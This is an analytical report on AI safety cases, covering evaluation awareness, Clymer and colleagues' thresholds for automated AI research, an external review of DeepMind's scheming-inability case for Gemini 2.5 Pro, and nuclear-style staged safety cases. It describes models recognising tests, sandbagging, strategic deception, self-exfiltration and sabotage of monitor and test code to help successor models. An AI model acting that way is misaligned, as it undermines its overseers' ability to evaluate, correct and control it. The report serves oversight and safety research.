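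Running more tests would help if a model recognised each one independently. With *r* at 29 percent, ten passes in a row would lower the estimate from 5 percent to about one in 500,000. Even at 90 percent, ten passes would lower it to about 2 percent. But a model that recognises one shutdown scenario will probably recognise the next, so the tests are not independent. In the Mythos Preview results, suspicion was also most common in the scenarios that matter most for losing control of a model, so the average understates the problem there.

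Tests of ability have a related weakness, because a model that recognises a test might do badly on purpose. In its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses both deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

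In 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers could still use tests of stealth and situational awareness to support an inability argument for the latest Gemini models. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* argues that a model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully in deployment. This inference is strongest for a model far below the threshold. Near the threshold, a low score is ambiguous because the model may already have enough of the tested abilities to fail on purpose.

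### What can be secured in advance

The third step is more convincing for methods than for evidence. Test results for this year's model are only limited evidence about next year's, so a developer cannot simply reuse good results later, but it can use them as a baseline. If it has measured stealth across several generations of weaker models, a sudden drop in a stronger model's score would look suspicious, whereas the same score without that history might look reassuring.

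Methods carry over better. For example, to check a tool that uses a model's internal activity to detect whether the model suspects it is being tested, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Such cases are easier to construct with models that are poor at hiding things. If researchers start building the tool only after models have become good at hiding things, they may have no trustworthy results to check it against.

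The same reasoning applies to monitors. Before any model reaches the threshold, a developer could run control evaluations on a monitor, using human attackers and weaker models, and decide in advance what result would require it to stop relying on the monitor. It could also record how often each model identifies ordinary work as a possible test, to notice if the gap between tests and real use widens.

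### If the change is gradual, or other evidence remains

Critics of an early deadline can argue that models may cross this threshold gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social, economic and decision-making domains. The Mythos Preview figure is also consistent with gradual change, since the model considered the possibility of a test in fewer than a third of the transcripts. If test recognition increases slowly, the developer can give its tests slightly less weight and strengthen its other evidence with each new model.

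However, one ability could still jump suddenly even if people lose control over society slowly. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own assessment that the relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". When change is gradual, no particular result forces anyone to act, so a developer could choose a limit beforehand. In the example above, if it wants a single pass to bring its estimate below 1 percent, it can accept a value of *r* no higher than about 10 percent. Above that, it would need further evidence before going ahead.

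Some of that evidence could come from inside the model. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued in May 2026 that evaluators need deeper "white-box" access because evaluation awareness can undermine assessments. White-box access lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. For example, Mythos Preview's internal workings showed that it was treating the situation as a possible test, but its answers didn't mention this. An evaluator who read only the answers could have trusted a clean result too much.

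Real use is another source of evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that tests before deployment should no longer be the main basis for control. It would rely more on staged deployment, live data from running systems, incident handling and repeated authorisation. Evidence from real use has a considerable advantage because there is no test for the model to recognise. But opportunities to do irreversible damage are so rare that ordinary monitoring reveals little about how a model would behave if it had one.

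Anthropic's August report shows how a developer can combine sources of evidence. One of its main claims is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. Only one of the four supporting claims rests on the assessment of the models' alignment. The others concern experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that Anthropic designed to be adversarial, and the covered models' own training. If tests of the newest models lost much of their value, the argument would be weaker but would not fail. The four supporting claims are less independent than they look, though, because Anthropic's experience with earlier models presumably also came partly from tests.

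In the report, Anthropic is less confident about what would happen if that main claim were wrong, and considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe caused by undiscovered pervasive misalignment. The overall case therefore depends more on the models being trustworthy than on Anthropic's ability to contain them, and evidence of trustworthiness is what weakens most when models recognize that they are being tested.

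Because other evidence can replace some of what the tests lose, requiring everything to be complete before a model can recognise any test is too strict. But white-box tools, agreements with outside evaluators and reliable monitoring all take time to prepare, so a developer that plans to rely on them later still has to start now.

### Two thresholds for automated AI research

A model that recognises a test can spoil the evidence about itself. Once AI agents do much of a company's research, they could also spoil the evidence about other models, because they would write and run the experiments and summarise the results. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes what developers should have in place by then. It came out of a two-day workshop where 20 participants from several countries generally agreed on two thresholds and four recommendations.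 The paper's contributors came from organisations in China and the West.

A company reaches the first threshold when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. It meets this test if it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The definition covers experiments, infrastructure and security work.

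Two safeguards should be ready by that point. First, staff should thoroughly understand how the company trains its models, how it tests them and why it believes they are safe. Otherwise, misaligned agents might falsify safety experiments, put harmful material into training data, or fail to report bad behaviour when the company uses them as monitors. Clymer and colleagues want staff to fully understand the safety-critical details, not just have a record of them. Staff also should not rely on AI systems to judge safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. The paper offers no way to measure understanding, but a company could perhaps ask its engineers to explain a safety result to an outside reviewer without AI help.

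Second, the company should be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting a training run that nobody approved. This could involve monitoring, limits on each experiment's computing power, and internal security. The company should also have a plan for restricting or shutting down agents when it sees suspicious activity. Unless there is strong evidence that the agents are trustworthy, these measures have to work even against agents that try to undermine them.

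AI agents cross the second threshold if they can improve themselves or other systems to catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with little computing power and help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little" computing power means less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training, which is still far more than most thieves could obtain. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI systems may never cross this threshold, because software improvements alone may not produce such fast progress.

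Before the second threshold, developers should be ready to quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that AI-accelerated research creates or worsens, including risks from agents used internally. Otherwise, governments might not learn of a new danger until a developer releases a product. The paper suggests continuous evaluation of internal models and interviews with technical staff, and says governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly.

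The developer should also have security good enough to stop its AI systems from copying themselves out of the company, and to stop insiders and highly resourced attackers from stealing critical software. Theft would matter more at this stage because a stolen system could keep improving. Clymer and colleagues expect this security to take years of concerted effort and to go far beyond what leading AI companies were doing in 2025.

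The thresholds are not binding, so a company could cross the first one without breaking any promise. The paper calls them "communication tools, not triggers for action", although it also describes strong autonomous research ability as a natural deadline for the main safeguards.

### Where models stood in late 2026

Companies may reach the first threshold at different times. In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. On that evidence, Google would be below the first threshold.

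Anthropic may be closer to the threshold. If METR is right that the company's progress has doubled in speed and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, removing AI would slow progress by 40 percent, from 2 to 1.2 times the historical rate. Across METR's plausible range for the acceleration, the loss would be 18 to 53 percent. Laying off half the technical staff would probably reduce the company's output by somewhat less than half, since it would keep its best people and all its computers. The two losses are similar enough that Anthropic could be on either side of the threshold. The comparison is rough, because METR estimated the overall pace of AI progress, while the definition concerns productivity in software research.

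A controlled trial in which some staff work without AI agents for a while would give a better answer. The paper suggests such trials as an indicator for the second threshold, but they would work just as well for the first.

Google's and METR's findings show no sign that AI has crossed the second threshold, and the fact that humans are still involved at Google is evidence that it hasn't been crossed there. But it would be difficult to show that a model was safely below the threshold. Clymer and colleagues proposed no specific metric because they thought it hard to forecast whether rapid improvement would continue beyond a year.

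Companies have changed their thresholds for AI research. In February 2025, the first of Google's research levels applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. By September, Google had dropped both the word "can" and the figure. The word "can" gave Google a leading indicator that its current rule lacks, because the level could apply before a model had been used this way. The figure would have made the level easier to compare with estimates like METR's. Anthropic's August report also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to its policy.

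The safeguards are unfinished. OpenAI's monitoring of training runs is a step towards the second recommendation, but California's regular risk summaries fall short of the rapid disclosure in the third. On the fourth, Google still treats its strongest recommended security as a task for the whole field. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review may be a useful extra check, but under the first recommendation it could not replace human judgement unless the company had independent grounds for trusting Claude.

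### Starting two years ahead

The paper says most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation. It also says automation is unlikely to surprise developers, and recommends tracking indicators such as how much code agents write and strengthening control and security as automation increases. This approach works for measures a company can add in small steps, but less well for security against the best-resourced attackers, which a company cannot complete in the few months between one indicator and the next.

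In April 2025, Clymer and colleagues projected that by early 2027 AI agents might complete software tasks that take human experts a working week, which left developers little time to prepare. The forecast has held up well. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, the best public models would go from 27-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks in about two months. A developer that began its preparations when the paper appeared would not have finished them yet.

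At that doubling time, the time horizon grows about a hundredfold in two years. Work on a safeguard that takes two years to build must therefore start by the time models reach 1 percent of the capability threshold, even if testing and review take no time. For the illustrative 160-hour threshold used earlier, 1 percent is about 1.6 hours, which OpenAI's o3 had already passed in 2025.

AI agents could speed up the work, and the paper mentions security measures that use AI assistance. But a developer that relies on agents to build safeguards faster needs people who can check the agents' work, so it has to carry out the first recommendation before much of the rest.

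## A safety case written before the threshold: Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model, while the model was still below the company's instrumental reasoning thresholds. Mary Phuong and colleagues presented it in the paper on stealth and situational awareness discussed above, arguing that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. Nearly a year later, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case step by step in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found many problems with it, and some of their objections affect how early a developer has to start on the next safety argument.

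### The two branches of the argument

Phuong and colleagues did not try to show that the model had good intentions. They supposed that it was misaligned and argued that it would still be too weak to do severe damage:

1. To cause severe harm in its deployment, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
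3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm in its deployment, even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. To support the first, the researchers considered three ways a model might do the damage, which were sabotaging code, research, and decisions. They based the stealth requirement on comparing models with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They based the situational awareness requirement on earlier writing about deceptive AI, which they described as expert consensus.

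To support the second premise, the researchers had to show that their test tasks for each ability reflected that ability and that the model did badly on them.

The first premise makes the case look much stronger than the tests alone would. Suppose Google is 90 percent sure that the model lacks each ability, and any errors in these two judgments are independent. If severe harm needs both abilities, the argument has a 1 percent chance of failing, because Google would have to be wrong about both. If either ability were enough, that chance would be 19 percent. Much of the reassurance therefore comes from a premise about companies and their oversight, which testing the model cannot confirm.

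### The tests and the scores

In each of the five stealth tests, the model had to achieve a devious objective without raising suspicion. In one, it worked as a customer support agent and could resolve more tickets by breaking rules that slowed it down, but a separate system made occasional checks and penalised violations. In other tests, it had to hide the traces of an action, get forbidden content past an automated filter, or steer a person's decision.

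The eleven situational awareness tests measured whether the model could reason about itself as a program running in a particular environment, and then change that environment. In most of them, the model's own configuration prevented it from finishing a task. For example, the limit on the length of its answers might be too low for the answer it had to give, so the model had to notice the limit and raise it.

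For stealth, the researchers compared the model with people attempting the same tasks, since the first premise concerns the level of skilled humans. Only a few people took part, and the researchers warned that these baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt". For situational awareness, they set a minimum pass rate for the model. They called their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

Google tested the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro 50 times on each test. The model failed every attempt at eight of the eleven situational awareness tests. Its highest success rate on those tests was 42 percent, on one that required it to give itself access to more tools. It did better on the five stealth tests. Its success rates were low on three of them, but it succeeded about 44 percent of the time on the one about steering a decision and about 35 percent of the time, similar to human performance, on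 one called Oversight Pattern.

Of these scores, those on situational awareness support the safety case most. Google's summary also attributed the low risk of severe harm to the model's limited situational awareness. The model already matches people on two of the five stealth tests, so it is not obviously far below the line there, even if those people were not especially skilled.

Zero successes in 50 attempts also does not rule out rare success. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time would still score zero about 60 percent of the time. Rare success is less worrying for stealth, because a failed cover-up leaves evidence that may lead someone to restrict the model. By contrast, a model that fails to notice a useful setting usually leaves no such evidence, and it can try again in the next session.

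### How the reviewers worked

The six members of the review team each spent about one day a week on the project for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and criticising safety cases. Robin Bloomfield, who contributed to the review, helped create the method.

In Assurance 2.0, a developer breaks its main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. It must explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one, and why each piece of evidence supports its claim. Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. The developer has to answer each defeater, or estimate the remaining risk and justify accepting it. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

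The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid adopting each other's views. They then checked its scope and logic, weighed the test results, looked for ways the model could cause harm, and built "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the original has not established its conclusion. The review is deliberately one-sided, in that the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe to offset the bias of people defending their own product. They had little contact with Google beyond an initial clarification and a chance for the company to comment on a draft.

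Barrett and colleagues still praised Phuong and colleagues for making their argument explicit, publishing their tests for others to run, and naming several of the argument's weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of that nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, also credited Google with a high level of detail and with open-sourcing the tests. Barrett and colleagues found 20 defeaters when they checked the argument's logic, and Google had already identified ten of them. They objected that Google had expected the case to hold despite those ten, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

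### What the case was supposed to cover

Phuong and colleagues had not defined "severe harm", which caused the reviewers trouble before they reached the argument. In another paper, Google DeepMind had described it as harm "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide exactly where to draw the line. The reviewers adopted their own definition, a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

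The main claim was also broader than the argument for it. The paper's text is about harm through scheming, but the claim in the safety case diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". A misaligned model might cause harm without scheming, for example by openly pursuing a badly specified goal.

The case also did not make clear whether the "internal deployment" it covered meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model that helps with research in one division can do far less damage than one that edits the code behind Search or Android. The reviewers could not tell whether the "model" included the software, memory and tools around it.

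Finally, they could not establish whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release. The public dates do not show this either. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, which critics called a broken promise (Fortune, 2025). Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, said a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. The safety case also came out in May. Google may well have had the results earlier, since it tested the March version, but outsiders could not examine the argument until people were already using the model.

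The answer affects how harshly we should judge the case. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision. If Phuong and colleagues had meant only to demonstrate a method, many of the gaps would be forgivable. The reviewers also say the gaps reflect the state of the field.

By November 2025, though, Google was relying on the argument. *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that outside testers found the new model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that this could affect users, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Google released the model, and the report says the company had set no explicit criteria for an acceptable level of this risk. The stricter standard seems fair at that point, because an argument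 that a company uses to set aside evidence of deception should meet a higher standard than an interesting research paper.

The tests have since become more important in Google's formal rules. Under its April 2026 framework, a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for development and deployment, so Google can rely on tests showing that the model falls short of those levels and doesn't have to write a safety case.

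### Whether severe harm really needs great stealth

The reviewers' most important objection is to the first premise. They looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight, to show that such harm does not require exceptional stealth.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, the people involved had access to a system where one mistake could spread very quickly, and the usual checks let the mistake through without anyone having to hide it.

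The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion line for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage meets it. The outage was an accident, though, and Phuong and colleagues were writing about deliberate sabotage. A defender of their work could say that an accident shows little about how well oversight catches someone who means to do harm.

The answer is incomplete, because a saboteur could make the same faulty change and call it a mistake, and would not need to stay hidden for long if all the damage happened within an hour. The reviewers also briefly mention the French bank Société Générale, which is probably a better example. It lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader had concealed unauthorised positions.

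How much these cases weaken the premise depends on what "severe harm" means, which Google's researchers did not define. If severe harm starts at $1 billion, ordinary oversight has plainly failed to prevent it. If it means significant harm to humanity, none of the three examples comes close, and the premise might survive.

The comparison with employees has other problems, several of which Phuong and colleagues had raised themselves. A model works faster than a person and may produce more code than anyone can review. Many copies can run at once and share the same flaw. A company under commercial pressure may watch its AI agents less closely than its staff. Any of these would reduce the stealth a model needs. The reviewers add that Google described its oversight too abstractly to assess, without specifying who reviews the model's work or how quickly they could stop it.

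The situational awareness requirement also had less support than the word "consensus" suggested. Phuong and colleagues cited two works for it. The first, a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra, supports the idea that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness but does not establish how much. The second, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that need none, such as reward hacking. This objection weakens the broad claim in the diagram more than the narrower one about scheming, because it is hard to see how a model could deceive its overseers without knowing they exist.

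A more practical worry is that users will describe a model's situation to it, so the model may not need to work this out. Staff put internal documents into prompts, and the surrounding software may store what the model learns for later sessions. The software can also break a job into many small steps that each look harmless. A deployed system could therefore be more aware of its situation and stealthier than the model was in a test. The reviewers may overstate this slightly when they say that Google tested the model in isolation, since Google gave it software that helped it plan and reflect. That software still offered much less than the tools and memory of an agent working inside a company.

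For these reasons, the reviewers recommend that Google show the model lacks both abilities, in case either ability alone is enough. This is much harder to show. In the earlier example, it raises the chance of error from 1 percent to 19 percent.

### How much the failed tests prove

The reviewers weighed each result by asking how much more likely it would be if Google's claim were true than if it were false. They graded the results in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because numbers would have been too subjective.

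| Google's claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks capture the ability that matters | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| The model did badly on the tasks | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks the ability the argument requires | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The safety case depends on the bottom row. The tests are reasonable evidence of what the model did in them, but much weaker evidence of what it could do elsewhere.

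The reviewers found the tests on hiding traces and evading a filter the most informative of the stealth tests, because a model with great stealth ought to do well at both. A poor score in the customer support test could simply mean that the model plans badly. The two tests on which the model did about as well as people were only weak evidence against Google's claim, because a model might do well for reasons other than stealth, such as being persuasive.

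The situational awareness tests overlap heavily. Nine of the eleven check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. If each independent failure doubled the odds that a model lacks the ability, eleven would multiply the odds by 2,048, while three would multiply them by 8.

The tests also measure action rather than awareness. A model that never edits the file may not have noticed the problem, may have noticed it without knowing what to do, or may have chosen to leave it alone. Each test took place in a single session, so none could detect awareness that builds up over weeks of work. Most of these tasks would also miss situational awareness like Mythos Preview's private suspicion that it was being tested.

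Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that a model might underperform on purpose, but took no steps to rule it out. This seems fairly unlikely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it often failed to find any credible strategy and struggled with long plans. Gemini 3 Pro, however, scored much lower than its predecessors on Oversight Pattern. The drop may be noise or a side effect of training, but a developer that wants to keep using an inability argument needs a way to tell whether the model underperformed on purpose.

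One of the reviewers' objections would apply to any set of behavioural tests. They note that safety-critical industries typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion. Showing that by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. Google ran 800, with 50 attempts at each of 16 tests. But this standard would reject a test-based inability argument for any model, however weak. The objection is better understood as a reason to add other kinds of evidence, such as examining the model's internal workings, checking the test software independently, and controlling changes to the model after testing.

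The last of these is an issue in practice. The stealth and situational awareness results for Gemini 3 Pro came from an earlier version. Google expected the final version to perform similarly because its general capability tests had found no material change. That is reasonable if those tests would detect a change in stealth, which nobody has shown.

### Damage that a later model inherits

Even perfect tests would show only what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do by itself. Barrett and colleagues describe "precursor pathways", in which a current model weakens a company's defences and a more capable successor later causes the harm.

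Google uses its models to write and review code, some of which may run the systems that monitor and test later models. A misaligned model could subtly weaken that code, for example by making a monitor overlook certain activity or a safety test slightly too easy to pass. Each change might look like an ordinary error and get through review. Months later, Google would run the weakened tests on the next model and find it safe.

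The reviewers think a model would probably need situational awareness to do this deliberately, but would generally not need much stealth. People who check AI-written code already have more of it than they can examine closely, and they tend to trust it. If the reviewers are right, the first premise is false for this kind of harm. Phuong and colleagues had included code and research sabotage among their threats, but they disagree with the reviewers about how skilled the saboteur has to be.

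A second pathway requires no bad intentions. Staff first give the model low-risk work and check it carefully. The work is good, so they assign harder tasks and check less. Eventually the model maintains systems that nobody at the company fully understands, and people would not know if something had gone wrong. Clymer and colleagues' recommendation about staff understanding was meant to prevent this.

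The reviewers rate deliberate sabotage as low to moderate in plausibility but rising, and the gradual loss of understanding as highly plausible without strong oversight. These ratings come from group discussions among people who had little information about how Google uses its models internally, and the reviewers cite no case of a model committing such sabotage. The closest evidence is from tests of Gemini 3 Pro, in which outside testers found it better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models, though it did not consistently succeed at sabotage that took several steps. They concluded that it was unlikely to be able to cause a catastrophe in this way by itself.

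Precursor pathways bring some deadlines forward. If the harm comes through a successor, a developer can't wait for a model to reach the stealth threshold before protecting its monitors and tests. The developer needs independent review of that code, and people who understand it, before letting any model substantially change it. Checking the code afterwards is possible but much harder, because nobody knows which of thousands of changes to distrust.

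The same goes for a simpler danger: an employee gives an agent far more access than it needs. In the reviewers' examples, stealth and situational awareness would help the model cause harm but are not necessary, so Google could be right that its model lacks both and still have an accident.

### How long the argument lasts

Phuong and colleagues expected the safety case to hold for the model's immediate successors over about four months. Gemini 3 Pro arrived six months after the paper, and Google ran the tests again. The new model solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests. Google found its performance broadly similar to that of the Gemini 2.5 models, with a few improvements in situational awareness, so Google could make the same argument for at least one more generation.

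Google can't expect to make this argument indefinitely, because it depends on models lacking abilities that Google is trying to build. Someone who asks an AI agent to fix a program wants it to notice that a setting is blocking the job, and to change the setting or ask for permission. Nine of the eleven tests measure roughly that behaviour. Stealth draws on creativity and planning, and deception draws on an understanding of what other people believe. These abilities also make a model more useful for honest work, so Google would have to limit its own products to keep the scores low.

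Google will have to start on a control argument before the inability argument fails. The inability argument holds, on its own terms, until a model has both abilities, but the safety margin is gone once the model has one, because the argument then depends on a single set of tests. A developer could set its alert threshold at the point where a model gains either ability, and aim to have a tested control argument ready before it gains the second. By that rule, Google had reason to start in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was already matching people on some of the stealth tests.

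Google had started on at least one part. A control argument that depends on reading a model's reasoning only works if people can understand that reasoning. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google checked this while the inability argument still held, and found that 99.98 percent of transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85 percent appeared informative about the model's output. The company would still need to show that a monitor reading those transcripts catches a model that is trying to mislead it. But it now has a baseline for detecting whether later models' reasoning becomes harder to read.

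Outside review takes time as well. The six reviewers took three months to respond once to a safety case meant to last about four months. They published on 27 April 2026, long after the case had lapsed and ten days after Google replaced the framework they had assessed it against. The review could have been much faster, since it took about four person-months of work, which six people working full time could finish in roughly three weeks. Many of the reviewers' main doubts had also come up in the first reading. They say that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early and asked Google for the missing definitions and risk analysis before going further.

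A developer that wants an outside opinion before a decision therefore has to involve reviewers while it is still writing the case. Before the final model exists, it could agree with them on what counts as severe harm, where the model will run and which test results would defeat the argument. Google may already be doing some of this. The loss-of-control assessment in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate parts on its scope and key assumptions, which the reviewers had struggled to find in the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

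## Building a safety case in stages and keeping it valid

British nuclear operators write a safety case for the next step, take that step, and then write a fuller case using what they have learned. Google's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, was a single document about a finished model, and its writers expected it to hold for about four months. People debating deadlines often treat every safety case like Google's, as something a developer either has or lacks on a particular day.

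### How a nuclear plant gets from drawing board to operation

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites. One standard licence condition, which ONR explains in guidance for its inspectors, requires the operator to have arrangements for producing safety cases that cover everything from design to decommissioning. Under ONR's technical assessment guide on safety cases, each stage should have an adequate case before it begins. The typical stages are:

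1. Early design. In a preliminary safety report, the operator identifies the main hazards, chooses safety criteria and explains in broad terms why it should be possible to build and run the plant safely. Much of this is a statement of intent.
2. Construction. Before building starts, the operator shows that the detailed design meets the safety objectives. By then ONR wants confidence that the structure will perform its safety functions and that the layout does not rule out safe operation.
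3. Commissioning. Before start-up, the operator shows that the plant as built meets the criteria. There may be one case for tests without radioactive material and another for tests with it.
4. Operation. The case now needs fully developed arguments and evidence, along with operating limits and requirements for maintenance and training. The operator updates it after modifications, equipment failures and inspections.

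Further safety cases cover shutdown and decommissioning. ONR does not require this division, so operators can merge or split stages. ONR can set hold points, where work stops until the regulator is confident about the next step.

An early safety case can be adequate even with large gaps, as long as the operator is open about them. ONR expects the operator to list what it cannot yet demonstrate and to carry its assumptions forward into the next case. The operator should settle open issues before moving on, or else justify going ahead and explain how it will settle them later. The principle is that the operator should work out how to control a hazard before the risk "materially" exists. For example, a plant without fuel cannot melt down, so the operator can still be gathering evidence about fuel handling while the builders pour the foundations, but it should have finished gathering evidence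 about the foundations by then.

Whether a case is complete therefore depends on the step it has to justify.

Working in stages has not prevented excessive paperwork in the nuclear industry. In June 2026 the regulator replaced two older guides with the current one, after a government review called for a fundamental reset of how operators develop safety cases. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) says the aim is to return to practical documents that operators use to run their sites, rather than ones they write mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

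### The Nimrod, whose safety case came decades late

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and 14 service personnel died. Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review, published in 2009, examined the aircraft's safety case, which was written decades after the Nimrod entered service. ONR considers the findings so relevant to nuclear safety that it gives its inspectors a list of them.

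Several of the faults Haddon-Cave saw in the Nimrod safety case and similar ones come from starting late. The writers of such cases dig through decades-old design documents, which Haddon-Cave called "archaeology", and describe the aircraft as its designers intended it, ignoring how it has aged. They also set out to argue that the aircraft is safe when they should be looking for reasons it might not be. The people who knew the Nimrod best had little part in its case. Operators at its base did not know that the original safety case existed, and the full version could be opened from only one computer terminal, at a contractor's site.

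Haddon-Cave also endorsed a list of seven safety-case traps compiled by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. One is the "apologetic safety case", which avoids uncomfortable truths so that nobody has to face a redesign. Kelly considered the biggest trap to be treating the document, rather than a convincing argument, as the goal.

A developer that writes its first safety case after training is in a similar position, though its model is weeks old rather than decades old. It has already paid for the training run and can't change the architecture or the pretraining data without paying for another. The comparison is limited because other faults on Haddon-Cave's list, such as excessive length and routine outsourcing to consultants, could spoil an early case just as easily, and because a single accident can't show how much an earlier case would have helped.

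### What an AI developer could argue at each stage

Before training, an AI developer can show that its design does not rule out safe operation later, as a nuclear operator does with the layout of a plant, but it can't show that the finished model will behave well. For example, if the developer plans to rely on a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, an architecture that reasons in a form people can't read would make that monitor useless. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses obscured reasoning as an example of a risk that managers should consider before they develop a new architecture, even one that would perform better.

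The case at this stage would also contain the control argument about isolation and security described earlier, along with a forecast of the model's future capabilities. The developer should record the forecast as an assumption, with the test result that would disprove it.

The next stage is equivalent to commissioning a nuclear facility without radioactive material. Before the new model gets any tools, the developer can run the whole training environment with an older model and plant some misbehaviour in it. Staff can then check, at little risk, that the alarm reaches someone, that a stop order works and that the records are complete.

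At checkpoints during training, the developer compares the model with the forecast. Suppose the safety case assumed that the finished model would have a time horizon of 30 hours, and the developer tested the isolation against attackers skilled enough to justify using it for models with horizons of up to 60 hours. If the model already has a horizon of 50 hours halfway through the run, it is still below the 60-hour limit, but the case probably won't cover the rest of the run. The developer can strengthen the isolation and extend the case, or stop training.

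The safety case for internal deployment starts with the questions earlier cases left open, particularly how the model behaved during training. The release case can then draw on evidence from staff's monitored use of the model.

Developers often train a model further after release, whereas a reactor does not normally go back to the construction stage. Developers therefore need a rule for which safety case to reopen after each kind of change. Giving customers a new tool might affect only the release case. Further reinforcement learning would require the developer to reopen the training case and then check whether each later case still held.

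### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases about training, after incidents in which its models broke through their restrictions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

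*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, reports that the documentation has to cover three layers of protection. The first is the training itself. People and AI agents check the data and tasks for flaws that would let a model score well by cheating, and OpenAI tracks whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The second is containment, which includes repeatedly attacking the isolated environment to find weaknesses and keeping records that nobody can alter. The third is live monitoring, under which a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time.

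Once the training team has written its case, someone from a different team writes a dissent. This person looks for flaws in the argument and makes an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior reviewers, each of whom can veto the run. They include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

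The dissent directly remedies another of Kelly's traps, in which an organisation has people who can build a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it. The individual vetoes could also help a lot. If three reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it in seven cases out of eight, while a majority would spot it in only four cases out of eight. The advantage is smaller in practice because the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company.

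The senior leaders who run the training are also accountable for the safety case and incident response, and this counts in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but it may also tempt them to write an apologetic case if a delay would hurt their careers more than an undiscovered flaw.

A problem that could undermine the case, such as a newly found security hole, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run immediately. This makes the safety case much harder to neglect, because the run depends on the case staying valid. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), staff should also be able to trace everything that a misaligned model was used for, including generating training data and grading other models. They could then remove its influence from later models, which would help limit the inherited damage that worried the reviewers of the Gemini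 2.5 Pro case.

After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by repeating parts of the training with one element removed or by resampling the model's behaviour. OpenAI should tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its conclusions after the investigation.

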